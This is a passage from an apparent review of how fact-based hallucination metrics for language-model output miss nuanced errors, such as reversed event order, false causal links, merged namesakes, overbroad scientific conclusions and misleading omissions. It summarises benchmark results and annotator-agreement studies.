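|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, program and one person | 92 | 86 | 68 | 75 | 24 | 84 |
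| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra | 75 | 78 | 51 | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | 36 | 70 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Laval University, program only | 59 | 44 | 36 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Eurecom | 0 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

No automatic method found any context errors. The best of them, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra, used rules to turn the statistics into simple sentences, selected those most similar to a sentence in the report, and had a language model mark the errors. It checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect an error that depended on the previous sentence. Eurecom's method was closest to a fact-based metric because it extracted claims and looked up each one in the data. However, its developers had designed it mainly for numbers.

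Laval's program had a classifier for context errors but found none. It had only 51 examples to learn from, out of 1,214 errors in the training reports. A person working with the program's highlights found three quarters of the context errors in the test, but 60 per cent of the passages marked as context errors this way did not match the annotators' list.

Thomson and Reiter also examined the 84 errors that every automatic method missed. Errors in plain numbers made up 8 per cent of these, compared with 33 per cent of all errors. Another 26 errors involved comparisons between teams, as when a report described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Fourteen occurred in phrases such as "the only other Net to reach double figures". To check that phrase, a program must find every Nets player who reached double figures and confirm that the report has already mentioned the others.

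Thomson and Reiter expected these harder errors to make up a larger share of the total as systems learned to avoid simple ones. Results from their three systems give some support for this. In the later count by Thomson and colleagues, the system with the fewest wrong numbers averaged 4.7 per report, while the system with the most averaged 10.3. But the system with the fewest wrong numbers made more context errors, at 1.1 per report compared with 0.2.

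Relation generation, an older fact-based metric for these reports, extracts triples from the text and checks them against the statistics. It can detect only wrong names and numbers, and Thomson and Reiter put its recall for those below 40 per cent. Two of the systems scored above 87 per cent for factual precision on this metric, even though their reports averaged 17 and 19 errors in about 300 words. One reason is that the metric's extractor was trained only on facts in the data, so it tended to miss invented ones.

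### Scope and certainty in summaries of research

Scientific findings usually come with limits on who took part, for how long and at what dose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often summaries widen them. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, 4,300 of them based on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 600 on 100 full medical articles. Coders looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

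- a statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", instead of the people studied
- a result in the present tense instead of the past
- a recommendation instead of a description of the result

"The drug cuts night-time attacks in people with asthma" would count on the first two grounds, and "Doctors should consider the drug" would count on the third. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from, and agreement between coders (kappa) ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

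In one case, the abstract concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, but contains no wrong name or number.

Across all models, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of the full articles with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect.

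The next table covers 100 medical abstracts and the more recent models. It shows how many summaries introduced a broad conclusion where the abstract had none. Twenty of the abstracts already had one, so the highest possible count is 80.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
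| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model here except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee report no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the abstracts, but this is weak evidence that there was no difference. The number of texts with a broad conclusion rose from 20 to 40 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an increase just short of statistical significance.

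Peters and Chin-Yee tested these models in March 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The coding also depends on grammar, not on whether the evidence justifies the broader claim. Few readers would object equally to leaving out "mild" and to changing "cut" to "cuts", and some would consider the change of tense ordinary style.

### Errors that readers dispute

One objection to counting nuanced errors is that some are reasonable inferences or harmless additions. Suppose basketball data list a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not its location. A report that places the game in Memphis is very probably right, though the data do not strictly support it. Thomson and colleagues argue that good summaries should include such inferences, and they count one as an error only if it is actually false.

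A strict ban on inference would reject many answers that readers accept. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 40 answers that annotators had judged faithful to the retrieved passages. One checklist item ruled out inferences, causal links and generalizations beyond what the source directly supports. Between 21 and 22 of the 40 failed this item, mostly because answering a question from several passages requires some inference. FaithBench, a collection of labelled summaries by recent models, has separate categories for doubtful and harmless hallucinations.

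#### How much annotators disagree

Annotators agree closely when the answer is clear. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared models' answers with verified ones and reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. *LongNovel* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of novels, reports kappas from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for wrong numbers, but its procedure filtered out ambiguous cases.

Agreement is lower when such cases remain. FRANK's annotators had a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence was faithful. For sentences that all three judged unfaithful, their kappa on the type of error was 0.39. Clinicians who looked for hallucinated sentences in medical summaries for *CARE* (2026) agreed with each other with F1 scores from 0.44 to 0.80, although some of these scores are based on only a few sentences. In *VeriTrail* (2025), alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.38 for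 claims that at least one annotator was unsure about.

People also disagree about which sentences are ambiguous. The linguists and experts who labelled ambiguity for *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) ended with a kappa of about 0.73.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them missed an error. In the basketball reports, a single annotator found 82 to 87 per cent of the verified errors, and any two together found more than 95 per cent. Four people then checked 796 errors on which the original annotators had not agreed exactly, and all four confirmed 88 per cent of them. Other disagreements remain no matter how carefully people read. The annotators could not agree on the claim that a team's "frontcourt did most of the damage", because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. *VeriTrail* also reports both kinds of disagreement among its disputed claims.

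Another difficulty is that annotators have read the article, so they may not notice when a summary would mislead someone who hasn't. In FRANK, when two annotators marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third usually saw no error at all. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to annotators having just read the article and knowing who a pronoun such as "they" refers to. Annotators may likewise overlook other misleading sentences when they know facts that the summary leaves out.

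#### The limit on agreement

Disputed cases limit how closely any metric can match people's judgments. Suppose all readers agree on 60 of 100 outputs and split three to two on the other 40. A metric that always gives the majority's verdict will match a randomly chosen reader on 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 84 outputs, and no metric can do better on average. Two randomly chosen readers would agree on about 81.

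Correlations have a similar limit. If each annotator's ratings combine a shared judgement with independent random error of the same size, then:

> highest possible correlation with one annotator = √(correlation between two annotators)

If two annotators' ratings correlate at 0.49, a perfect metric would correlate at 0.70 with either one's ratings. A metric can therefore agree with annotators better than they agree with one another. Averaging three annotators' ratings would raise the metric's limit to about 0.86, because some of the random error cancels out. If annotators disagree more about nuanced errors than about wrong names, the limit is lower for nuanced errors.

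Published labels can also be wrong. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) compared the labels of SummEval and the CNN/DM part of QAGS with verdicts by GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Where at least one model disagreed with the label, two of the researchers judged the case again. They overturned 22 of 41 labels in QAGS and 78 of 100 in SummEval. In 34 of the SummEval cases, three experts had given the summary full marks but both models found unsupported content, and the researchers agreed with the models in all 34.

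These rates probably overstate how often the original labels were wrong. The researchers saw the models' explanations before deciding, and they did not re-examine any label that both models agreed with. The researchers also initially disagreed with each other on 12 per cent of the QAGS cases and 17 per cent of the SummEval cases.

#### The case against a yes-or-no label

Reiter argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that a yes-or-no label is too simple for real use, partly because hallucinations differ in severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient's care may suffer, but the same mistake about the patient's wife will probably do no harm. A system that hallucinates more can therefore be better if fewer of its hallucinations are serious.

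Reiter also points to borderline cases, such as a text that describes a tourist attraction 10 km away as "close". Some of these depend on expert knowledge. A comment on the essay gives the example of a patient's record that mentions diabetes and a summary that adds that the patient depends on insulin. The addition follows from the record if the diabetes is type 1, but not if it is type 2.

Reiter counts any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. This definition covers Isaiah Thomas's 15 points and would also cover the misleading omission in the asthma example. But it makes the label depend on what readers infer, which can vary by reader. Severity grades would not remove this difficulty, since people would first have to agree on what the statement leads readers to believe.

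Another approach is to record how many annotators see an error. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) did this for 120 short texts that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. Each text had 19 to 22 usable judgements, and the annotators often disagreed. Simple word overlap with the description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the share of annotators who saw a hallucination, almost as high as the best entailment model's 0.67.

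This is evidence against dismissing word overlap, but it does not show that word overlap detects nuanced errors. When other annotators marked errors in a larger set of these texts, they found information missing from the description in 20 per cent of them, misleading information in 19 per cent and contradictions in 7 per cent. Word overlap is well suited to finding missing information, and the correlation of 0.63 is not broken down by error type. The marks were also unreliable. Two groups of annotators often highlighted different passages, with F1 scores of 0.28 to 0.34 for overlap. Schmidtová and colleagues had experts review 60 of the marked passages, and 32 contained no error.

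## What is lost when a text is split into separate facts

Splitting a text into facts gives a verifier something definite to check, but it discards whatever the text conveys through the order or combination of those facts. Two summaries of the end of the asthma source show the effect:

> The maker raised the price of the drug, and two clinics stopped prescribing it.
>
> Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug, and the maker raised the price.

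An extractor would find the same two facts in both summaries. The source supports both, so each summary has a factual precision of 2/2, even though the second reverses the order of the events.

Factual precision is the average of separate verdicts, each of which depends only on the source and one fact. Two texts with the same facts therefore get the same score, whatever order the facts are in and however accurate the verifier is. A text could present ten events in any of 3,628,800 orders without changing its score. Texts with the same facts would also score the same if the verdicts were probabilities, or if some facts counted more than others.

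It fails only if the two texts yield different facts, which can happen when a text states how its facts are linked. A plain "and" doesn't do this, but if the second summary had "and then the maker raised the price", an extractor could add a third fact, that the price rise came after the clinics stopped prescribing the drug. The source contradicts this, so precision would fall to 2/3.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, similarly distinguishes what a claim states from what it implies. Splitting a claim can preserve its truth but not its implications. Even its truth is not certain to be preserved, because none of the surveyed work offers a criterion for when it is.

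### True facts about different people

A verifier that checks each fact separately can miss that the facts are about different people. When asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the model Llama 2 13B wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, but 1936 is the birth year of a swimmer and 1970 is the death year of an American football figure with the same name. The biography has a FActScore of 100 per cent even though it combines two people.

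Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, propose a modified metric, D-FActScore, for such cases. It has four steps:

1. Extract atomic facts, as FActScore does.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. Find the Wikipedia page that best matches each group.
4. Count a fact as supported only if its group's page supports it.

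> D-FActScore = number of facts that their own group's page supports ÷ total number of facts

The second step uses the whole paragraph, so it recovers information missing from the separate facts. One biography combined details of three men called John Hemming and said that a historian of the Incas had a degree in physics. Its FActScore was 100 per cent, but its D-FActScore was 71 per cent.

To test the metric, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). Models had to write a biography using only five retrieved passages, so mixing people up was a failure of faithfulness as well as factuality. Annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

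| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People that a reader would count | People that the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually described each person separately, while Llama merged them into one person. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied more sentences from the passages, which made its individual facts more accurate, whereas Tulu was better at distinguishing between people.

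An automatic version of D-FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 groups the facts and ChatGPT verifies them, ranked the models in the same order as the human D-FActScores, but its scores were 4 to 8 points too high. The automatic FActScores also placed Tulu slightly ahead of Llama, so the two metrics gave different rankings only when people did the scoring.

These models are old, and newer ones may confuse namesakes less often. The problem isn't limited to names. A summary of an article about two drug trials could take the number of patients from one and the result from the other, and each fact would pass the check if the extractor wrote only "the trial".

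D-FActScore is still lenient. If half of a biography's facts belong to one person and half to another, the best-matching page supports half of them, so the biography scores 50 per cent. The metric also checks the facts within each group separately, so it cannot detect a change in their order.

### True events in the wrong order

Changing the order of events can shift blame from one person to another. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which Mike turns violent, he and Amy break up, and Amy then goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

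Their benchmark, MontageLie, tests whether metrics notice such changes. It has 1,303 sources, of which 637 are literary texts and 666 are transcripts of television series. The sources average about 4,200 words. Each comes with a correct summary of about 260 words and four false ones, which Zheng and colleagues made in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini splits the correct summary into a chronological list of events.
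2. A program shuffles the list.
3. GPT-4o-mini writes a new summary one event at a time, under instructions to treat each event as happening after the ones before it.

The shuffling program controls how far the new order departs from the old one by counting inversions. An inversion is a pair of events that appear in the wrong order. A list of n events contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so dividing by that number gives a score between 0 and 1:

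> disorder = number of inversions ÷ [n(n − 1)/2]

The asthma source has three main events: the trial, the price rise and the clinics' decision. If a summary swaps the last two, one of the three pairs is inverted, so its disorder is 0.33. A complete reversal would have a disorder of 1.

The four false summaries differ in disorder, which ranges from 0.80 to 0.90 for the easiest to detect and from 0.05 to 0.15 for the hardest. The table gives each metric's AUC in per cent, where 50 is random guessing.

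| Metric | Disorder 0.80–0.90 | 0.55–0.65 | 0.30–0.40 | 0.05–0.15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| ROUGE-2 | 54.57 | 54.93 | 54.71 | 54.63 | 54.71 |
| AlignScore, sentence by sentence | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| Qwen3 32B, judging the whole text | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini, judging the whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
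| DoveScore, with GPT-4o-mini | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

FActScore's average is almost exactly the 50 per cent expected from the argument about sums. The same model did much better when it judged the whole summary, so the failure comes from the splitting, not the model.

ROUGE-2 and AlignScore do slightly better than chance, but probably not because they use the order, since their AUC barely changes as disorder falls from about 0.85 to 0.10. A more likely cause is that people wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the false ones, so their wording may differ. Such differences could have raised the other methods' scores too. The two whole-text judges and DoveScore do get worse as disorder decreases, as expected of methods that use the order.

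Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini retell each summary with a different narrative technique, such as a flashback, while keeping its meaning. The metrics gave the retold versions scores similar to those of the original summaries. Zheng and colleagues count this as a strength, but it is weak evidence, because a metric that ignores order would pass the same test.

#### Adding order to the score

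DoveScore, the repair that Zheng and colleagues propose, separates events from descriptive facts such as "octopuses have three hearts". A language model checks every fact against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by their order in the source and once by their order in the output. The order score is 1 minus the disorder between the two lists. The published formula weights events and descriptions by how many there are of each, and it simplifies to:

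> DoveScore = (correct events × order score + correct descriptive facts) ÷ all facts

Suppose a summary lists the three asthma events with the last two reversed, and also includes the descriptive fact that the patients had mild asthma. All four facts are correct, so factual precision is 4/4. The order score is 2/3, so DoveScore is (3 × 2/3 + 1)/4, or 0.75.

The penalty for reversing two events depends on how many other events the summary contains. If there are no others, the order score and DoveScore are both 0. If the two are neighbours in a list of ten, only one of 45 pairs is inverted, and the events keep 98 per cent of their credit. Readers could draw the same false conclusion in both cases, so DoveScore's measure of how much of the order is wrong is a poor guide to how badly the order misleads.

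DoveScore's advantage in the experiment was also small. It beat GPT-4o-mini's judgement of the whole text by an average of one percentage point and did worse on the least disordered summaries. An AUC of 65 per cent means that a false summary would still outscore a correct one about a third of the time. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by current standards, and a stronger one might sort events more accurately. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step needs the most work.

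Putting events in order also requires enough of the source to establish when they happened. *LongNovel* notes that programs that retrieve passages by similarity often return ones that don't form a continuous narrative. A verifier could confirm each event from such passages and still be unable to tell which came first.

### Links that the text states

A summary can have its events in the right order and still give the wrong cause. Chiang and Lee mention a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and concern different subjects, so neither a check of each fact nor D-FActScore would catch the false causal link. DoveScore would also miss it, because neither fact is an event. Chiang and Lee leave this problem to future work.

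Here the text states the link with the word "because", so an extractor could preserve it. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how often extractors preserve such links. Four annotators checked the 451 facts that SAFE had extracted from two models' answers to 14 prompts. About 13 per cent of the facts were incomplete, and half of these had lost a condition. For example, one answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20 to 50 per cent or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE kept the fall in price but dropped the condition. Each answer also contained on average 1.24 statements about time, cause or condition that were missing from all the extracted facts.

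VeriFact, the resulting metric, uses three language models to look for incomplete facts and missing links. It then rewrites the incomplete facts and adds a new fact for each missing link. Together, the models flagged 89 per cent of the incomplete facts and 85 per cent of the missing links that annotators had found. Individually, they agreed poorly with the annotators (average kappa 0.33), but Liu and colleagues accepted false alarms because rewriting a complete fact does little harm. The repair reduced the number of missing facts by 37 per cent.

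Other systems try to prevent the loss through the extractor's instructions. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* prompts the model to list relations such as cause, time, contrast and attribution before splitting a sentence. For summaries of dialogue, *Don't Scroll Back* (2026) has the extractor write a stated cause or sequence as a separate fact. For summaries of reports that combine text and tables, *LOOMSUM* (2026) instead keeps a figure and its stated explanation in one claim, even if they are in different sentences.

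The last two approaches can give very different scores. Suppose a summary contains only the sentence "The drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent, which led the maker to raise the price." The source supports the drop in attacks and the price rise, but not the causal link between them. Precision is 2/3 if the link is counted as a separate fact, and 0 if the whole sentence is counted as one claim.

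Splitting can even expose a false link that a verifier misses in the full sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant increases the production of one protein, changes another and causes the degeneration of certain neurons. The benchmark labels this claim false and a version with "delaying" instead of "causing" true. The verifier accepted both versions when given the full sentences. When given the false claim in parts, it accepted the two correct parts and rejected the false cause. Splitting preserved the causal link because a single verb expressed it.

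None of these methods would catch the reversed asthma summary, because that summary has no linking word to preserve. *LOOMSUM* tells the extractor not to add causes or relations that the summary doesn't state. This rule is sensible, because if the extractor guessed at implied causes, the metric would sometimes penalize a text for claims it doesn't make.

### Small facts and sufficient context

An extractor also has to attach the right amount of context to each fact. If it attaches too little, a verifier may check the fact against the wrong person, time or condition. Attaching too much can make the verifier reject an otherwise correct fact because one detail is wrong.

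In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) turn this trade-off into two requirements. Decontextuality means that a claim read alone must have the same meaning as it had in the text. Minimality means choosing, from the rewrites that meet the first requirement, the one that the most possible evidence documents would fully support.

Their main example is a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which contains the claim that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. With only the name, a document about another Ann Jansson could support the claim. Adding her date of birth and her club would make the claim harder to verify, because many documents about her lack those details.

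To produce such claims, GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the subject and checks its stored knowledge for other people with the same name. If it finds any, it adds a distinguishing feature, such as profession or year of birth, to the claim.

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. They counted a verdict as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's page.

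| Form of the claims | Correct verdicts, all claims (%) | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims (%) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts | 68.7 | 22.4 | 7.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting | 73.4 | 31.9 | 9.9 |
| Simple request to add context | 76.2 | 33.6 | 15.6 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7 | 38.8 | 15.0 |

Every form of rewriting helped, and the simple request had the highest overall accuracy. The evidence for molecular facts is their better results on unsupported claims and a manual review of 25 claims, in which 52 per cent of the molecular facts had the right amount of context, compared with 24 per cent for SAFE and 16 per cent for the simple request. The review was small, and even with molecular facts the verifier judged only 39 per cent of the unsupported claims correctly.

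Gunjal and Durrett also measured the harm from adding too much detail to a claim. One extractor changed "The album" to "The *compilation* album" in the claim "The album was released in 2018", which then fails if the evidence doesn't mention that the album is a compilation. In an experiment with artificial evidence, such additions caused problems for 1.7 per cent of claims with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6 per cent with the simple request. A biography can contain dozens of facts, so even a low rate could affect several.

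#### Giving the verifier both versions

DnDScore (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the verifier the source, a short fact and a longer version of that fact with context added, and the verifier judges only the short fact. The paper illustrates the need for this with a faulty biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. The short facts are that he was a director, that he was highly influential and that he worked in the 1930s. Only the last is false, but if an extractor adds context to each, all three mention the 1930s and fail verification.

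Context can also expose errors. "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" is true of some sitcom, but the sitcom in the biography was *The Matt Payne Show*, in which he did not appear. FActScore accepted the short fact, while DnDScore rejected it.

On a set of machine-written biographies, adding context changed 17 per cent of the verdicts, nearly all from unsupported to supported. Many of the short facts had contained pronouns, so it was unclear whom they were about. Only about 0.5 per cent of the verdicts changed from supported to unsupported. Most of the benefit is therefore that fewer true facts fail, which makes the score fairer but does not help much in finding errors.

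Scores for the same biographies varied widely with the method used. The average was 33 per cent with short facts alone, 46 per cent with context added to each fact, and between 42 and 62 per cent with different versions of DnDScore. A reader comparing the 33 with the 62 might think that one model was nearly twice as accurate as another.

#### Qualifiers as separate parts of a fact

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, combine a relation triple with any number of qualifiers. Their example is a text that places France in Europe and gives its population, as of 2026, as 64.5 million excluding overseas departments. The metrics split it as follows:

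| Metric | Facts about the population |
|---|---|
| RefChecker | One triple for the figure, one for the year and one for the exclusion |
| VeriScore | One sentence with the figure, the year and the exclusion |
| TriQua | One triple for the figure, with two qualifiers for the year and the exclusion |

RefChecker's first triple, (France, has population of, 64.5 million), reaches the verifier without the year or the exclusion, so the verifier may compare it with the wrong figure. VeriScore's sentence has all the context but passes or fails as a whole. TriQua's verifier also receives the whole fact, but it marks which parts are wrong. The score counts each triple and each qualifier as one unit and removes duplicates:

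> TriQuaScore = number of supported units ÷ total number of units

If the text gave the wrong year, VeriScore would accept one of two claims, for a precision of 1/2. TriQua would accept three of four units, including the one that places France in Europe, for a score of 3/4.

Partial credit is reasonable when a fact remains useful without the wrong qualifier, but less so when the qualifier determines whether the source supports any finding at all. If a summary claimed that the asthma drug cut night-time attacks by 30 per cent *in children*, TriQua could accept the triple and reject the qualifier, for a score of 1/2, even though the trial included only adults and so produced no result for children.

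Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared the metrics on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the original FActScore study. They ran each metric with five language models. The table gives the lowest and highest results.

| Metric | Pearson correlation with human scores | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 0.86–0.90 | 8.5–10.1 |
| VeriScore | 0.88–0.89 | 8.7–9.0 |
| TriQua | 0.89–0.91 | 7.9–8.5 |

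TriQua had the lowest average error with all five models, but the correlations were very close. With one model, RefChecker's correlation was 0.90 and TriQua's was 0.89. In a sample of 157, chance alone can move a correlation of this size by about 0.02.

The human scores also favour metrics that count small units, because each biography's score is the share of its atomic facts that annotators marked as supported. When TriQua's developers scored each triple and its qualifiers as a single claim, without partial credit, the correlation fell by 0.01 to 0.02 and the average error rose. Partial credit therefore brings the score closer to a count of atomic facts, but perhaps not to readers' judgement of the biography.

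The human score is an average of verdicts on separate facts, so rearranging a biography to suggest a false cause would not change it. A metric could have a correlation of 1 with these scores and still miss every error that comes from the order of the facts. Biographies also consist largely of names, dates and places, which fit easily into triples.

LongFact, a set of longer answers on subjects such as psychology and virology, provides better evidence for qualifiers. Two language models judged whether each extracted fact preserved the meaning of the text. They accepted 98 to 99 per cent of TriQua's facts, 96 to 97 per cent of VeriScore's and 91 to 93 per cent of RefChecker's, which are plain triples. Plain triples distort abstract statements more often, at least according to these judges.

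TriQua's qualifiers can also record a stated cause or sequence, so TriQua could detect some false links. But it keeps only the qualifiers that are in the output. If a summary drops "mild" or "may", TriQua has no separate unit for the missing word, and it catches the error only if the verifier detects that the source's claim is narrower or less certain than the summary's.

### Splitting only when necessary

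*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and uses its structure to decide how closely to check it. It finds pairs of entities that the sentence connects and draws them as a graph, with entities as points and connections as lines. If all the points are connected and no two are more than three lines apart, the verifier judges the sentence in one step.

Otherwise, the verifier checks each pair separately, with the full sentence still in its prompt. One contradicted pair is enough to reject the sentence. If some pairs can't be decided, the system writes a new claim about the undecided part of the sentence and searches for more evidence.

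Wang and colleagues compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, using GPT-4o-mini and evidence from the web. When the possible verdicts were supported, contradicted and undecided, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy was 57 per cent and VeriScore's was 52. When contradicted and undecided were merged into one label, ElementCheck scored 73.8 per cent and VeriScore 74.4, a difference that was not statistically significant. ElementCheck is therefore better at distinguishing false sentences from unproven ones, but there is no clear evidence that it finds more unsupported sentences.

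The graph contributed little to the system's accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tried choosing the same share of sentences for the closer check at random or by simpler rules, such as sentence length. These alternatives reached a balanced accuracy with two labels of 65.1 to 65.7 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for the graph. Searching again when parts were undecided made a much bigger difference. In a version without the graph rule, it raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16 to 52 per cent, but lowered the share of supported sentences accepted from 95 to 89 per cent.

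Keeping sentences whole preserves qualifiers, hedges and any order within the sentence. A verifier that checks "Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug, and the maker raised the price" could detect the reversal. If the two events are in separate sentences, it can't, because it checks each sentence separately. The argument about sums therefore applies to sentences as well as atomic facts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method only partly addresses errors that depend on several sentences or on broader claims about causes.

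### Implication and omission

An output can pass all these checks and still mislead. "Two clinics stopped prescribing the drug after the eight-week trial" falsely implies that they stopped because of the trial, but the sentence concerns the right drug, its events are in the right order, and "after the eight-week trial" is a correct qualifier. Checking the sentence as a whole doesn't catch the error either, because the source entails everything it states.

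Misleading omissions also escape these checks, because the facts that remain are all correct. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of how information changes when several language models discuss a news article, found that it matters which facts are lost as well as how many. Without caveats, conditions or counterevidence, the remaining facts can be misleading even if there are many of them.

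To detect this, the study gives a language model all the facts from an article and the subset that remains, and asks whether the subset would significantly mislead a reader. This method still uses atomic facts, but the model judges the subset as a whole instead of averaging separate verdicts. *RCMN* (2026), which examines 2,216 cases from public debate, most of them misleading, also concludes that checking whether individual claims are true is not enough to identify misleading statements.

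*What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares interpretations by examining whether readers of a news preview (a headline and an image) would understand the event differently after reading the full article. The open models in the study often failed to make this comparison. After being trained to contrast the preview's interpretation with the article's, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or outperformed one with 235 billion.

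The misleading previews usually lacked a particular piece of background rather than reframing the whole story. In the asthma example, the missing piece would be "which they did not test". A system of this kind could find the omission by comparing what readers of the summary and readers of the source would believe about severe asthma, but its result would depend on how well a model can predict readers' inferences.

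## How well fact-based metrics agree with people on recent model output

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes metrics that rely on surface similarity or basic factual checks as "inherently unable" to detect nuanced hallucinations, though its examples include slightly altered dates and numbers, which fact-based metrics catch fairly well. A metric that misses other nuanced errors, such as reversed events and misleading omissions, can still agree well with people if those errors are rare or if readers overlook them too.

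### An argument with four premises

The claim that fact-based metrics agree poorly with people because they miss nuanced errors depends on four premises:

1. Extracting facts keeps only part of a text's meaning.
2. Nuanced errors lie mostly in the part that extraction loses.
3. Nuanced errors make up a large share of the errors of current models.
4. People count nuanced errors as errors.

The conclusion depends on all four. If models still mostly invented names, a metric could miss every nuanced error and still correlate well with people's judgments, as in the earlier example with 40 invented names and 10 nuanced errors. If people also accepted claims that dropped a hedge, they would agree with the metric even though both were wrong.

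There is good evidence that extractors preserve most of what a text states. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a language model extracted from 15 responses. One claim misreported its response, 13 needed more context to be understood, and the model missed 3 others. For *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), five clinicians each compared one hospital discharge summary with the facts extracted from it. On average, they rated the extraction 4.8 out of 5 for faithfulness and completeness.

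These checks are small, and a list of facts can pass them without preserving the order or emphasis of the text, as with the reversed asthma summary. Extraction therefore mainly loses what the facts convey together. If the text drops a hedge or widens the scope of a claim, the extracted facts can still contain that error, and the verifier then has to detect it.

### How common nuanced errors are

There is little evidence on how common nuanced errors are in current output. Peters and Chin-Yee found many summaries that stated a scientific conclusion more broadly than the source did, but they did not count the other errors in those summaries, so we can't tell from their figures what share of the errors were of this kind.

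*AraHalluEval* (2025) sorts errors by type for models writing in Arabic. In answers to questions, factual contradictions were the most common type, followed by generic or imprecise statements, wrong values and wrong names. In summaries, the most common types were fabrication and inconsistency with the context. Some of the inconsistencies may be nuanced, but most of these categories describe errors that a fact-based metric should detect.

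*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers in its search results, with physicians' lists of what a good medical answer should contain or avoid. Missing content accounted for 89 per cent of the accuracy points that the answers lost, and stated errors for 11 per cent. Factual precision does not measure missing content. But an answer can lose points for leaving out useful advice without misleading anyone, so the share lost to misleading omissions could be smaller than 89 per cent.

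The same study found that the number of stated errors detected depends on how specific the check is. When judged on a general criterion, 93.4 per cent of the answers contained no incorrect information. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also named specific wrong or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. On these questions, 22.2 per cent of the answers made at least one such claim.

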